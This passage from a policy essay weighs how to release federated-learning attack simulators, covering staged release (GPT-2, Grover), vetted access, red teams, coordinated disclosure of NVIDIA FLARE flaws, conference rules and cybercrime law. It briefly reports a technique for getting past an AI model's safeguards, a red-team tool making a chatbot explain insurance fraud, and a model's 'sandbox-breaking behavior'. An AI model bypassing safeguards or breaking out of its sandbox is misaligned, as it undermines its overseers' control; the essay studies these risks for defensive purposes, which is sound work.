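Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers give a release a "defensive bias" by putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those more freely than the attack. Counting defences is a poor way to judge whether a developer has done this. FedSecurity has more defences than attacks, but most of them address poisoning. Hu and colleagues say they left out baselines that use differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution, because their benchmark focuses on security instead of privacy. They point readers to a separate FedML library for it. A user can therefore download the data reconstruction attacks without seeing differential privacy, the most relevant protection against them.

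A stricter rule would require the developer to provide a defence they have tested against the attack, and to report how much that defence lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. The IBA backdoor would not meet this requirement, since none of the robust aggregation rules in BackFed's CIFAR10 tests stopped it.

Publishing a defence can also help attackers evade it. When OpenAI released GPT-2, it included a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's text. Three months earlier, it had estimated that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, so this one was too weak to use alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that attackers could use the detector to practise avoiding detection. For federated learning, these problems are reasons to pair an attack with a defence that limits every client's influence, such as clipping, rather than one that has to recognise the attacker.

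### Documentation

Hu and colleagues promise a datasheet covering the package's specifications, capabilities and intended uses. Their appendix also contains model cards, which are short descriptions of a trained model and its proper use, but these describe standard models that the researchers borrowed for their experiments. The card for ResNet, an image classifier, lists audio processing as out of scope, and the card for a text-prediction network lists non-sequential data. Neither exclusion helps users decide when running an attack is acceptable.

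A more useful document would state what each attack assumes, such as how many clients the attacker controls and what they can see, and which defences it beat in testing. That would stop an operator from treating an attack's failure in one simulation as proof of safety. The document could also state that users may attack only their own systems or those whose participants have agreed in writing. Malicious users would ignore this rule, but a well-meaning user, like the cancer centre that sends false updates to test its partners, might follow it.

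### Licences

FedMLSecurity uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the software for any purpose if they keep the required notices. The permission is irrevocable, so FedML could not withdraw it from people who already have a copy. The 2019 releases of GPT-2 and Grover included stricter terms. The University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset* contains the licence for Grover-Mega, the largest version of the fake-news generator. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that OpenAI's research partners signed.

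| | Apache 2.0 (FedMLSecurity) | Grover-Mega | GPT-2 partner agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any | Research or education; malicious use is a breach | Research uses listed separately for each partner |
| Passing it on | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden without permission |
| Reporting | None | None | An update every four weeks and a final report |
| Publishing results | No conditions | No conditions | OpenAI sees the manuscript 30 days before submission and may object only on safety grounds |
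| Liability | Developer disclaims it | User takes full responsibility | Partner's is unlimited, OpenAI's very limited |

A licence that restricts use would add little protection against the most likely attackers. A hospital administrator who poisons a shared model is already breaking an employment contract and probably the law, and nobody would notice if someone breached the licence by rehearsing an attack at home. The restriction would matter more against a person who openly sells an attack service built on the package, since the owner could ask a court or a hosting company to take the service down, much as Microsoft and Fortra did with Cobalt Strike.

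A restrictive licence burdens honest users. Under the usual definition, software whose licence forbids particular uses is not open source, so other open-source projects could not simply include it. Company lawyers might also hesitate over a term like "malicious", which leaves it unclear whether a network's own security team may run an unannounced test. For attacks that several packages already offer under open licences, the restriction brings almost no benefit. It makes more sense for a new attack that the developer gives only to selected users, because it forbids them to pass the code on.

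### What the delay of GPT-2 achieved

GPT-2 is the best-documented trial of staged release in AI. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

During those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing it, but no clear sharing of malicious code and little evidence that they understood machine learning. The discussion had faded by mid-May. The researchers think press coverage of the announcement prompted it, which suggests that publicly calling something too dangerous to release can attract people who might misuse it.

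The stages also produced evidence about marginal risk. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase, 0.19, as a reason for releasing the full model. A developer of attack simulators could likewise release a basic version and measure how much a more powerful one would add to the risk.

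The delay was weaker as a barrier. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the two students at Brown University published their version that month. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students had no earlier experience of language modelling, and training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their release shortened the wait for a model of that size from nine months to six.

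The students built their model by modifying the code for Grover, which the University of Washington team had put online. That team had followed OpenAI's example and held back its own largest model, but its code still made OpenAI's delay easier to get around. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. So a delay lasts only if everyone who could end it chooses not to, and OpenAI could persuade some of them but not all.

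OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, but that does not show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2's text was hard to control, so criminals might have ignored the full model even if it had come out in February. Governments could also have used language models without anyone noticing. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly people of low or middling skill, and a delay in releasing attack code would also mainly affect people at those skill levels.

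How long a stage should last depends on what defenders can do with the time. Postponing an attack module by six months achieves little if no platform adds a defence before the release. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Gokaslan contrasted OpenAI's delay with the month or so that is common for software flaws. A software vendor, however, can use that month to write a patch. For AI models, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) finds no standard period and estimates that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. It also reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developers first offered it through a hosted service.

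A delay also offers less protection as replication becomes cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that by May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for that price. OpenAI had released that version immediately, so the figure is not comparable with the students' $50,000. An attack module is protected only by the labour of programming it, because it has no training cost.

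### Access by request

The Grover team tried a different compromise, putting the code and smaller models online and giving Grover-Mega to more than 30 research teams that applied. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, defended this policy in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, arguing that researchers needed the model itself and that a restricted interface would either fail to stop malicious users or obstruct work on defences. But he found that checking every applicant took a lot of time, and he was uneasy that his team had made up the rules alone. The team released all the models several months later.

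Defenders needed access to Grover, a fake news generator, because it was also the best detector. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), the middle-sized Grover correctly classified 79.5% of articles when the fakes came from Grover-Mega, the largest version, compared with 70.1% for a GPT-2 detector of the same size. Grover-Mega itself reached 91.6%. With partial access, detectors trained mostly on text from the middle-sized model, plus 16 to 256 examples from Grover-Mega, still reached about 78%. That is roughly two thirds of the improvement over guessing (50%) that full access gave.

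The attack and the defence in a backdoor module are separate pieces of code. Operators can install a defence such as clipping without having any attack code, so the developer can publish the defence first, which the Grover team could not do. But operators need the attack code to test the defence on their own data, which is a reason to give some of them access to it.

Each additional recipient is another chance of a leak, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance a year of leaking a file through theft or carelessness (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 4% with OpenAI's four partners, 26% with 30 teams and 87% with 200 organisations. Vetting can lower each recipient's chance of a leak, but it takes effort. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with its partners, and Solaiman and colleagues proposed letting institutions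 pass one check and then use several models on the same terms.

A developer who alone decides which testers get early access may also favour friends or famous universities. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose these testers, so that they do not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Such a board would be excessive for a single backdoor module, but several simulator projects could share one.

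### Why a company can control a model more easily

Anthropic now runs vetted access on a much larger scale. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products, released in November, use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that the trusted partners had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June.

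This arrangement lets most people use the model for ordinary work while a smaller group uses its more dangerous abilities. It depends on safeguards, which users have found ways around. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned around the start of July, and Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

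Filters that are too strict also block legitimate work. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The company can adjust its filters because the model runs on computers it controls. It can also look for suspicious patterns in customers' requests, cancel accounts and cancel leaked passwords.

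A library of attack code has none of these controls once someone has downloaded it. It is small enough to email, and the user can run it offline and remove any filter. An agent may also be able to rebuild a short attack from its description, whereas rebuilding a frontier model is very expensive. Hu and colleagues stress that FedSecurity users can simulate attacks on any machine without uploading data or models. This makes monitoring impossible, but a hospital would be unlikely to use the package otherwise.

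A developer could offer a simulator as a hosted service, with public datasets and a log of every experiment. That would suit students and many researchers, but not a hospital that needs to test on its own records. The developer also could not tell from the log why someone had run a test. Hosting is therefore worth considering only for unusually powerful new attacks, such as those in which a malicious server alters the model to expose clients' data.

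### Testing under supervision

Researchers can get some of the benefits of a release without giving attack code to the public, for example by using a red team, a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In 2022 the US and British governments opened joint prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was one of the American organisers. Teams designed federated learning systems to detect financial crime and forecast infections in a pandemic. They worked with synthetic data, so a successful attack could not expose a real patient or bank customer. Separate red teams then attacked the finalists' systems, and the organisers announced the winners in March 2023.

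This format rewards skilled attackers for reporting what they find, and it tests complete systems instead of single aggregation rules. But the red teams concentrated on privacy, so the event revealed little about poisoning. It also tested only the finalists at one point in time, while an operator needs a new test whenever the model, the clients or the defence changes. Red team members also still know their methods afterwards, so supervision restricts access to the code more than to the knowledge.

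NIST also develops Dioptra, a testbed for measuring how well machine-learning models withstand attacks. It helps users repeat tests and track the results. But Dioptra is free and open source, so attackers can download it too. The supervision in a red-team event comes from the rules, the synthetic data and the owner's consent, which a testbed can't supply by itself.

A supervised test could be fairly simple for a small consortium. The four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance could copy their system, fill it with synthetic records and invite an outside team to control one of the clients. They would learn more about their own exposure from this test than from any published ranking. Most consortia would still need someone to supply the attacks, and that person would probably start with a public simulator.

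### A decision about a new backdoor

Suppose a university team is deciding what to release after inventing a backdoor that works against Krum and the median. The team has written the backdoor as a module for an existing simulator. It has also found a way of clipping updates that lowers accuracy by one percentage point but stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Nobody has published the attack, but the team suspects that a few attackers have found it independently.

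This example uses invented figures. People who already have the method make four attempts a year, each with a 50% chance of success against an undefended system. The defence cuts that chance by 80%. Public code would raise the number of attempts only to six, because most would-be attackers still lack access to anyone's training. Operators adopt the defence slowly, and fewer adopt it if they cannot test it against the attack. The expected number of successful attacks each year is the number of attempts times $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8a)$, where $a$ is the share of attempts made against defended systems.

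| Option | Attempts in years 1 and 2 | Share that meets the defence | Successful attacks over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 4, 4 | 0%, 0% | 4.0 |
| Publish everything at once | 6, 6 | 10%, 60% | 4.3 |
| Publish only the defence | 4, 4 | 10%, 30% | 3.4 |
| Publish the defence and give vetted testers the attack | 4, 4 | 10%, 45% | 3.1 |
| The same, with public attack code from year 2 | 4, 6 | 10%, 60% | 3.4 |

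Publishing everything at once does worst over two years, because attackers can act in the first year, before most operators do. It overtakes silence in the third year if adoption stays at 60%. Vetted testing does best. Even if the code leaked at the start of the second year and attempts rose to six, the total would be about 3.8, still lower than with silence.

The gaps between the options are small enough that one wrong guess could change their ranking. The most doubtful assumption is that the team can publish the defence without giving away the attack. A skilled reader may work backwards from a new clipping rule to the weakness it repairs. If that raised attack attempts by more than about 19%, publishing only the defence would be worse than publishing nothing. With vetted testing, the threshold is about 28%.

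On these figures, the team should publish the defence now, with enough results to show that it is needed, and offer the module to platform developers and to operators who want to test their own systems. The module should run only in simulation. The team should also set a date to reconsider, perhaps in a year, so that temporary secrecy does not become permanent through neglect. At that point, on security grounds alone, making the code public would be better than continuing to vet users only if at least about 72% of attack attempts would encounter the defence. Nobody can measure that share directly, but the team could count how many platforms enable the defence by default. It might reasonably publish the code sooner, because other researchers cannot check or improve on an attack they have never seen.

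The decision in this example would change in two cases. If the backdoor were a small variation on one that FLPoison and BackFed already include, the team could publish the module immediately, since withholding it would mostly inconvenience researchers. If the team had no defence that worked, operators would have nothing to adopt during a delay. The team would then do better to describe the weakness in general terms, withhold the code and full method, and work privately with platform developers until someone found a defence.

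## Disclosure norms, publication rules and the law

A team that finds an attack no defence can stop may want to warn the people at risk before it tells everyone else. Software security has an established procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure, and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is a standard account of it. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, acts as a go-between for researchers and software companies. The procedure usually goes like this:

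1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The vendor writes a patch while the researcher stays silent until an agreed date. If the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact them all and settle on one date.
4. The vendor releases the patch with an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions. The flaw usually also gets a CVE ID, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
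5. Users install the patch, and the researcher can publish the details.

Most disclosure policies set a deadline, because otherwise a vendor could delay the patch indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days. The procedure assumes that a vendor is responsible for the flaw, that the vendor can fix it, and that everyone can tell when it is fixed.

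### A bug in NVIDIA FLARE

All three assumptions held for a recent bug in NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source platform for federated learning. FLARE's clients and server exchange messages in a format called FOBS. Each message specifies the type of object the receiving program should build from it, and before version 2.7.2, the program loaded that type without checking it. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2*, any authenticated participant could use this to run Python code of their choice on the server that combines the updates.

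A client that took control of the server could have overwritten the shared model directly and read any updates that arrived unencrypted. NVIDIA fixed the flaw by listing the permitted types and checking against that list before loading anything. This barely inconveniences honest users, who can add their own types to the list if they need to.

It is unclear when NVIDIA learned of the flaw. The official entry, NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), lists the discovery as "unknown". NVIDIA reserved the number on 21 January 2026, but companies often reserve several numbers at once, so NVIDIA may not have known about this flaw then.

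By 15 March the fix was in the code, but the release notes mentioned only improved error handling. In the GitHub proposal *Update 2.7.2 release notes with CWE IDs for security fixes*, chesterxgchen (2026) objected that this wording hid the severity of the flaw. Security scanners and compliance teams search for standard labels, so they could easily miss a fix without one. The proposal supplied the labels and an accurate description, and it was public 44 days before NVIDIA's official announcement.

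That announcement, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), came out on 28 April and covered three flaws, all fixed in version 2.7.2. The FOBS flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) gives a higher score, 9.8, to another of the three, a flaw in FLARE's web dashboard that an attacker could exploit without an account. On 29 April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known exploitation of the FOBS flaw.

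Installing the new version removes all three flaws, but some people were still downloading older versions months later. According to pepy.tech's *nvflare*, at least 69% of downloads over a three-month period ending in the summer were of version 2.7.2 or later, and at least 17% were of older versions. The site does not break down the remaining 14%. The figures include automated downloads, and researchers repeating old experiments may need an old version, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many real federations remain exposed.

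FLARE had suffered from similar mistakes before. Until version 2.1.4, it read messages with Pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data it unpacks. The project then replaced Pickle with a safer format, according to Ecosyste.ms' *NVFLARE unsafe deserialization due to Pickle*. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting nvflare package* (2022) credits two outsiders, Oliver Sellwood and Elias Hohl, with the discovery. That fix closed only one route, and NVIDIA's *What’s New in FLARE v2.7.0* lists repairs to two more unsafe ways of unpacking data. Each time, though, users had a fixed version to install and a number they could check.

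### When no vendor can issue a patch

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor that gets past Krum. The researcher could write to IBM, Alibaba, Flower and FedML, which all offer Krum. But none has made a mistake, because their code does what Krum's inventors described. They could warn users or remove Krum, but an operator who then went back to plain averaging might be worse off.

The hospitals and banks that rely on Krum are harder to reach. No public register lists the federations in operation or the aggregation rule each one uses, and an operator might prefer to keep its rule secret. The researcher could ask the platforms to pass on a warning, but people can download open-source software without leaving an address. Only a public warning would reach most operators, and attackers could read it too.

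A deadline also achieves less. As with staged release, the delay helps only if defenders use it, for example to test whether another aggregation rule works better or to help a few operators check their own systems.

It is also harder to agree on when the problem is solved. FLARE either checks an object's type or it doesn't, but a better aggregation rule might cut a backdoor's success rate from 80% to 10% while making the model slightly less accurate for everyone, and the next version of the attack might bring the rate back to 50%. A phone company might accept that trade-off while a hospital refuses it, and neither can confirm that it is safe by checking a version number.

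CVE IDs are a poor fit for flaws in a general method, such as averaging client updates in federated learning. A scanner compares the version of a program on a user's computer with the versions in the CVE entry, so an entry for "every program that averages client updates" would flag all of them without offering a fix. CERT/CC has thought about this problem for years. In March 2020 it published a vulnerability note about a weakness in a whole method. Attackers can alter inputs so that classifiers trained by gradient descent misclassify them. Defenders could cite the note when they asked for money or time, but it included no patch. Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) opens by asking what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs.

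People who favour early disclosure often add that users should be free to decide how to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe note that this argument comes from computer security and loses its appeal when users have no good solution to the problem. In federated learning, it fits some participants better than others. A consortium of four hospitals can change its aggregation rule or stop training, but someone with a phone keyboard can do neither and may not know that the phone takes part in training.

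Data reconstruction is different because the operator who would receive the report may be able to carry out the attack. A researcher who discovers that a coordinating hospital could recover other hospitals' records should not report this to that hospital alone. It would be better to tell the other members at the same time, or a data protection authority like the one that assessed the Swedish heart-failure project.

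### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Several groups have tried to extend disclosure to flaws like these. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying existing disclosure policies to both data poisoning and ordinary software flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that machine learning needs its own procedure because of its particular difficulties. For poisoning, existing policies would give a researcher someone to write to immediately, but they were designed for flaws that can be patched.

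A third group wants shared forms and channels. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces this effort to a 2024 workshop, where participants asked for standard reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share what researchers find. Shayne Longpre and colleagues developed the proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which also called for legal protection for outside researchers. Their next project was a working system. (It is called FLARE-AI and has nothing to do with NVIDIA FLARE.)

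To design the reporting system in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing systems differ in basic ways. Only three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. One form has seven fields and another has 53. AI researchers often did not know that these channels existed.

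The AI laboratories' reporting programmes would be of little use to someone who had found a new poisoning attack. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take reports only about their own systems, so an attack on Gboard's training could be reported to Google, but no laboratory's programme would cover an attack on plain averaging in general. Google's programme also excludes one of the four types of prompt attack it defines. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects several models.

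Eight of the 12 systems accept reports about any company's AI. Two of those, run by CISA and the research non-profit MITRE, take only reports of events that have already happened. That leaves about six for an attack that works in a simulator but that nobody is known to have used. CERT/CC is probably the best choice because it can contact several platforms at once, while some of the others mainly keep public databases.

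FLARE-AI is meant to spare researchers this search. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The last question is included because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. The researcher then fills in at least six fields and gets a report that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can keep it or have FLARE-AI send it to chosen developers, coordinators and databases. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff review the report and contact the affected vendors if it warrants action. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also issue CVE IDs and public notes.

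Here is how the main approaches answer the three questions that a patch normally settles:

| Approach | Who hears first | How long publication waits | What counts as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | The vendor, or several vendors through a coordinator | Until an agreed date, often 45 to 90 days after the report | The vendor has released a patch |
| Lempinen and colleagues' advice to users of their attack tool | The vendor of the tested system | The vendor must hear "well in advance"; no number of days | The vendor has patched the flaw |
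| Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI | Whoever the researcher selects | The researcher and the recipients decide | Left to the recipients |

Lempinen and colleagues give their advice in a paragraph on the ethics of their tool, AVISE, and it suits their subject fairly well. Someone who uses AVISE to make a chatbot explain insurance fraud can write to the company behind the chatbot, which can retrain the model or add a filter. The advice would not help a researcher who has found a new way to defeat median aggregation.

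None of this establishes how long a researcher should wait when there is no patch. In the survey, only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the person reporting a flaw had already published it or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they need this to decide what is urgent. It is not yet known whether FLARE-AI will lead to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. They also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore does not store reports centrally, though recipients presumably store the reports they receive.

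In a workable disclosure process for a new attack on federated learning, the researcher might tell CERT/CC and the maintainers of the platforms that offer the defeated defence, and set a publication date at the start so that nobody could delay publication indefinitely. The maintainers would only need to describe the weakness in their documentation and offer the best available defence in the software, stating its effect on accuracy. This would achieve less than the repair of the FOBS flaw did, but it would leave operators better informed than a paper that appeared without warning.

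Most attack simulators don't need such a procedure because their attacks are already published. It is relevant when an attack first appears in a package, which could happen whenever a contributor accepts Han and colleagues' invitation to add a new attack.

### What conferences require

Conferences also expect researchers who publish attacks to share their code, so that others can check the results, and to avoid causing harm. These expectations can conflict. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, handle the conflict differently.

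USENIX Security expects authors to share their code, data and other materials by default, and those who withhold anything must explain why in the paper. Authors must also discuss the ethics of their work, including possible harm to people outside the research team and what they did about any flaws they found. A team that withholds attack code because operators have no defence can therefore still publish, but it has to persuade the reviewers that the danger is real.

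NeurIPS requires authors to fill in a checklist, but they may answer "no" to the question about code if they give a reason. Reviewers should not reject a paper merely because the code is missing. Other questions cover harm to society and safeguards for models or datasets that people could easily misuse. The guidance suggests precautions such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences along with attacks.

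NeurIPS does not require a paper to include code unless the code is its main contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. That exception covers most attack simulators. A team that invents one backdoor can describe it and keep the program private, but a team that builds a package of 14 known backdoors can hardly publish a paper about it without releasing the code. The rule therefore puts more pressure to release code on the team whose attacks are already public, which is a sensible result, although the exception was probably not written with attackers in mind. A benchmark that includes one new attack is a harder case, but its developers could leave that module out and still give reviewers everything they need to judge the rest.

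Both conferences also have limited influence outside the review process. Researchers often put a paper and its code online before any reviewer sees them, and rejecting the paper doesn't take the code down. A package also keeps changing after its paper appears. If someone wants to add a powerful new attack to a simulator two years later, the maintainers decide whether to accept it, and no ethics committee will look at it. A short contribution policy in the simulator project itself might do more than the conference's rules. It could require contributors to state whether an attack is already public and which defence they tested against it.

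### Laws on attack tools

Criminal law mainly punishes attacks, but in many countries making or distributing a tool for attacks is a crime too. Four texts show how lawmakers have tried to exclude tools with honest uses:

| Law | What the tool must be | What the person must intend |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for committing certain computer crimes | That someone use it for such a crime |
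| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | The same | The same; the preamble requires direct intent |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is such a crime | To prepare such a crime |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024), Article 11 | The same as in the Budapest Convention | The same as in the Budapest Convention |

The Budapest Convention is the oldest of these and the model for most of the rest. It obliges the states that join it to punish people who intentionally and "without right" make, sell, obtain or distribute such tools. Its drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would almost never be able to prove this. They also rejected covering every tool that criminals might use. They compromised on the word "primarily", which will usually exclude dual-use tools, according to the official commentary. Article 6 also exempts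 people who make or possess a tool for another purpose, such as authorised testing.

The EU directive repeats these conditions and clarifies the intent required. Its preamble acknowledges that a tool may be very well suited to crime and still have a legitimate purpose, such as testing the security of a product. It therefore requires direct intent, and a developer who only foresaw that some users might commit crimes does not meet that requirement.

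Germany's law worried security professionals more, because it refers to the program's purpose without the word "primarily". After it took effect in 2007, people who worked with such programs complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that it made their ordinary work a crime. In May 2009 the court dismissed the complaints as inadmissible, finding that the law did not cover their work. A program falls under section 202c only if its developer made or modified it with the aim of committing the listed crimes and this aim shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or in how the developer advertises it. Being suitable for crime is not enough. The court added that even someone who obtains malicious software commits no offence under this section if they want it only for authorised tests, because they are not preparing a crime.

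The newer UN convention closely follows Article 6 in its definition of a criminal tool and has a similar exception for authorised testing. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It enters into force 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, and by early 2026 only a few had done so. Digital rights groups and security companies have criticised the convention because they fear that governments could use it against researchers. Their concern is reasonable where courts are weak, since a prosecutor who ignores the intent requirement can make any testing tool look criminal.

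### How a simulator fares under these tests

FedSecurity would easily pass the purpose test. It runs attacks inside training that the user controls, it contains more defences than attacks, and its developers presented it as a way to compare the two. It has no feature for breaking into someone else's training or for hiding from an operator. The appendix in which Han and colleagues warn about misuse does not count against them under the EU directive, because it shows that they foresaw a danger, not that they wanted it.

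A developer would be in a worse legal position after adding a module that joins a live federation under false names, disguises its updates and has no setting for simulation, because the module would appear to be designed primarily for attacks. Advertising it as a way to ruin competitors' models would also make the developer's intent fairly clear. A tester with the operator's permission might still use the module lawfully.

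A seller can intend a crime without meeting Article 6's other condition, that the program be designed or adapted for crime. If someone downloaded FedSecurity and sold it unchanged on a criminal forum with instructions for attacking a bank, the sale might not satisfy Article 6, because the program was designed for research. Prosecutors could more easily charge the seller as an accomplice once a buyer attacked someone. If a programmer rewrote the poisoning code to run inside the bank's client software, that version would arguably be "adapted" for the crime.

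Laws on attack tools apply only if the planned act is one of the crimes they list, and whether it is can be less clear for attacks on federated learning than for ordinary hacking. An outsider who breaks into a hospital's computer to send false updates commits illegal access whatever the updates contain. A member of the federation, however, has permission to send updates. Article 4 of the Budapest Convention covers people who damage or alter computer data without right, and a prosecutor could argue that the member had no right to send false updates. The member might reply that the server altered the model by averaging the updates it received. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, especially if the members' contract requires honest training, but a court would have to decide.

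Data reconstruction fits the listed crimes even less well. A dishonest server operator receives the updates lawfully, without breaking into a computer or intercepting a message meant for someone else. Working out a patient's record from an update would probably breach data protection law or a contract, and in some countries medical secrecy. But Article 6 does not list those breaches, so it may not cover a program written only to reconstruct data. The laws on tools offer the least protection against dishonest operators, who benefit more from a simulator's ready-made code than dishonest clients do.

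The United States has a further gap because, when it joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to programs designed primarily for interfering with data or systems. Poisoning is a form of interference with data, so the convention does not oblige the United States to punish people who distribute tools for it. Prosecutors there can still charge attackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act punishes people who knowingly send code or information to a computer and thereby intentionally damage it without authorisation. Its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program.

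### Protection for honest researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is so broad that researchers have long feared prosecution for useful work. In May 2022 the US Justice Department responded with a policy directing federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. They must also use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Finding a flaw in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

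The policy guides federal prosecutors but gives an accused researcher no right to rely on it in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a company can still sue. Longpre and colleagues continue to call for safe harbours, which are promises by companies or lawmakers not to pursue researchers who follow agreed rules. A separate exemption from US copyright law lets security researchers bypass digital locks. When the government last renewed it, in October 2024, it declined to create a similar exemption for research on bias and other faults in generative AI. That refusal matters little for attack simulators, because a researcher who downloads open-source code has no lock to bypass.

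Someone who runs FedSecurity on their own computers with public data needs none of these protections, since they access nobody else's system. The protections matter when a researcher tests a live federation. The cancer centre from the earlier example sends false updates to find out whether its partners will notice. Its purpose may be honest, but it would struggle to show that it had designed the test to avoid harm if doctors at the other centres were already using the model. It could remove most of the legal risk by getting the other members' written agreement and testing a copy of the model that no doctor relies on.
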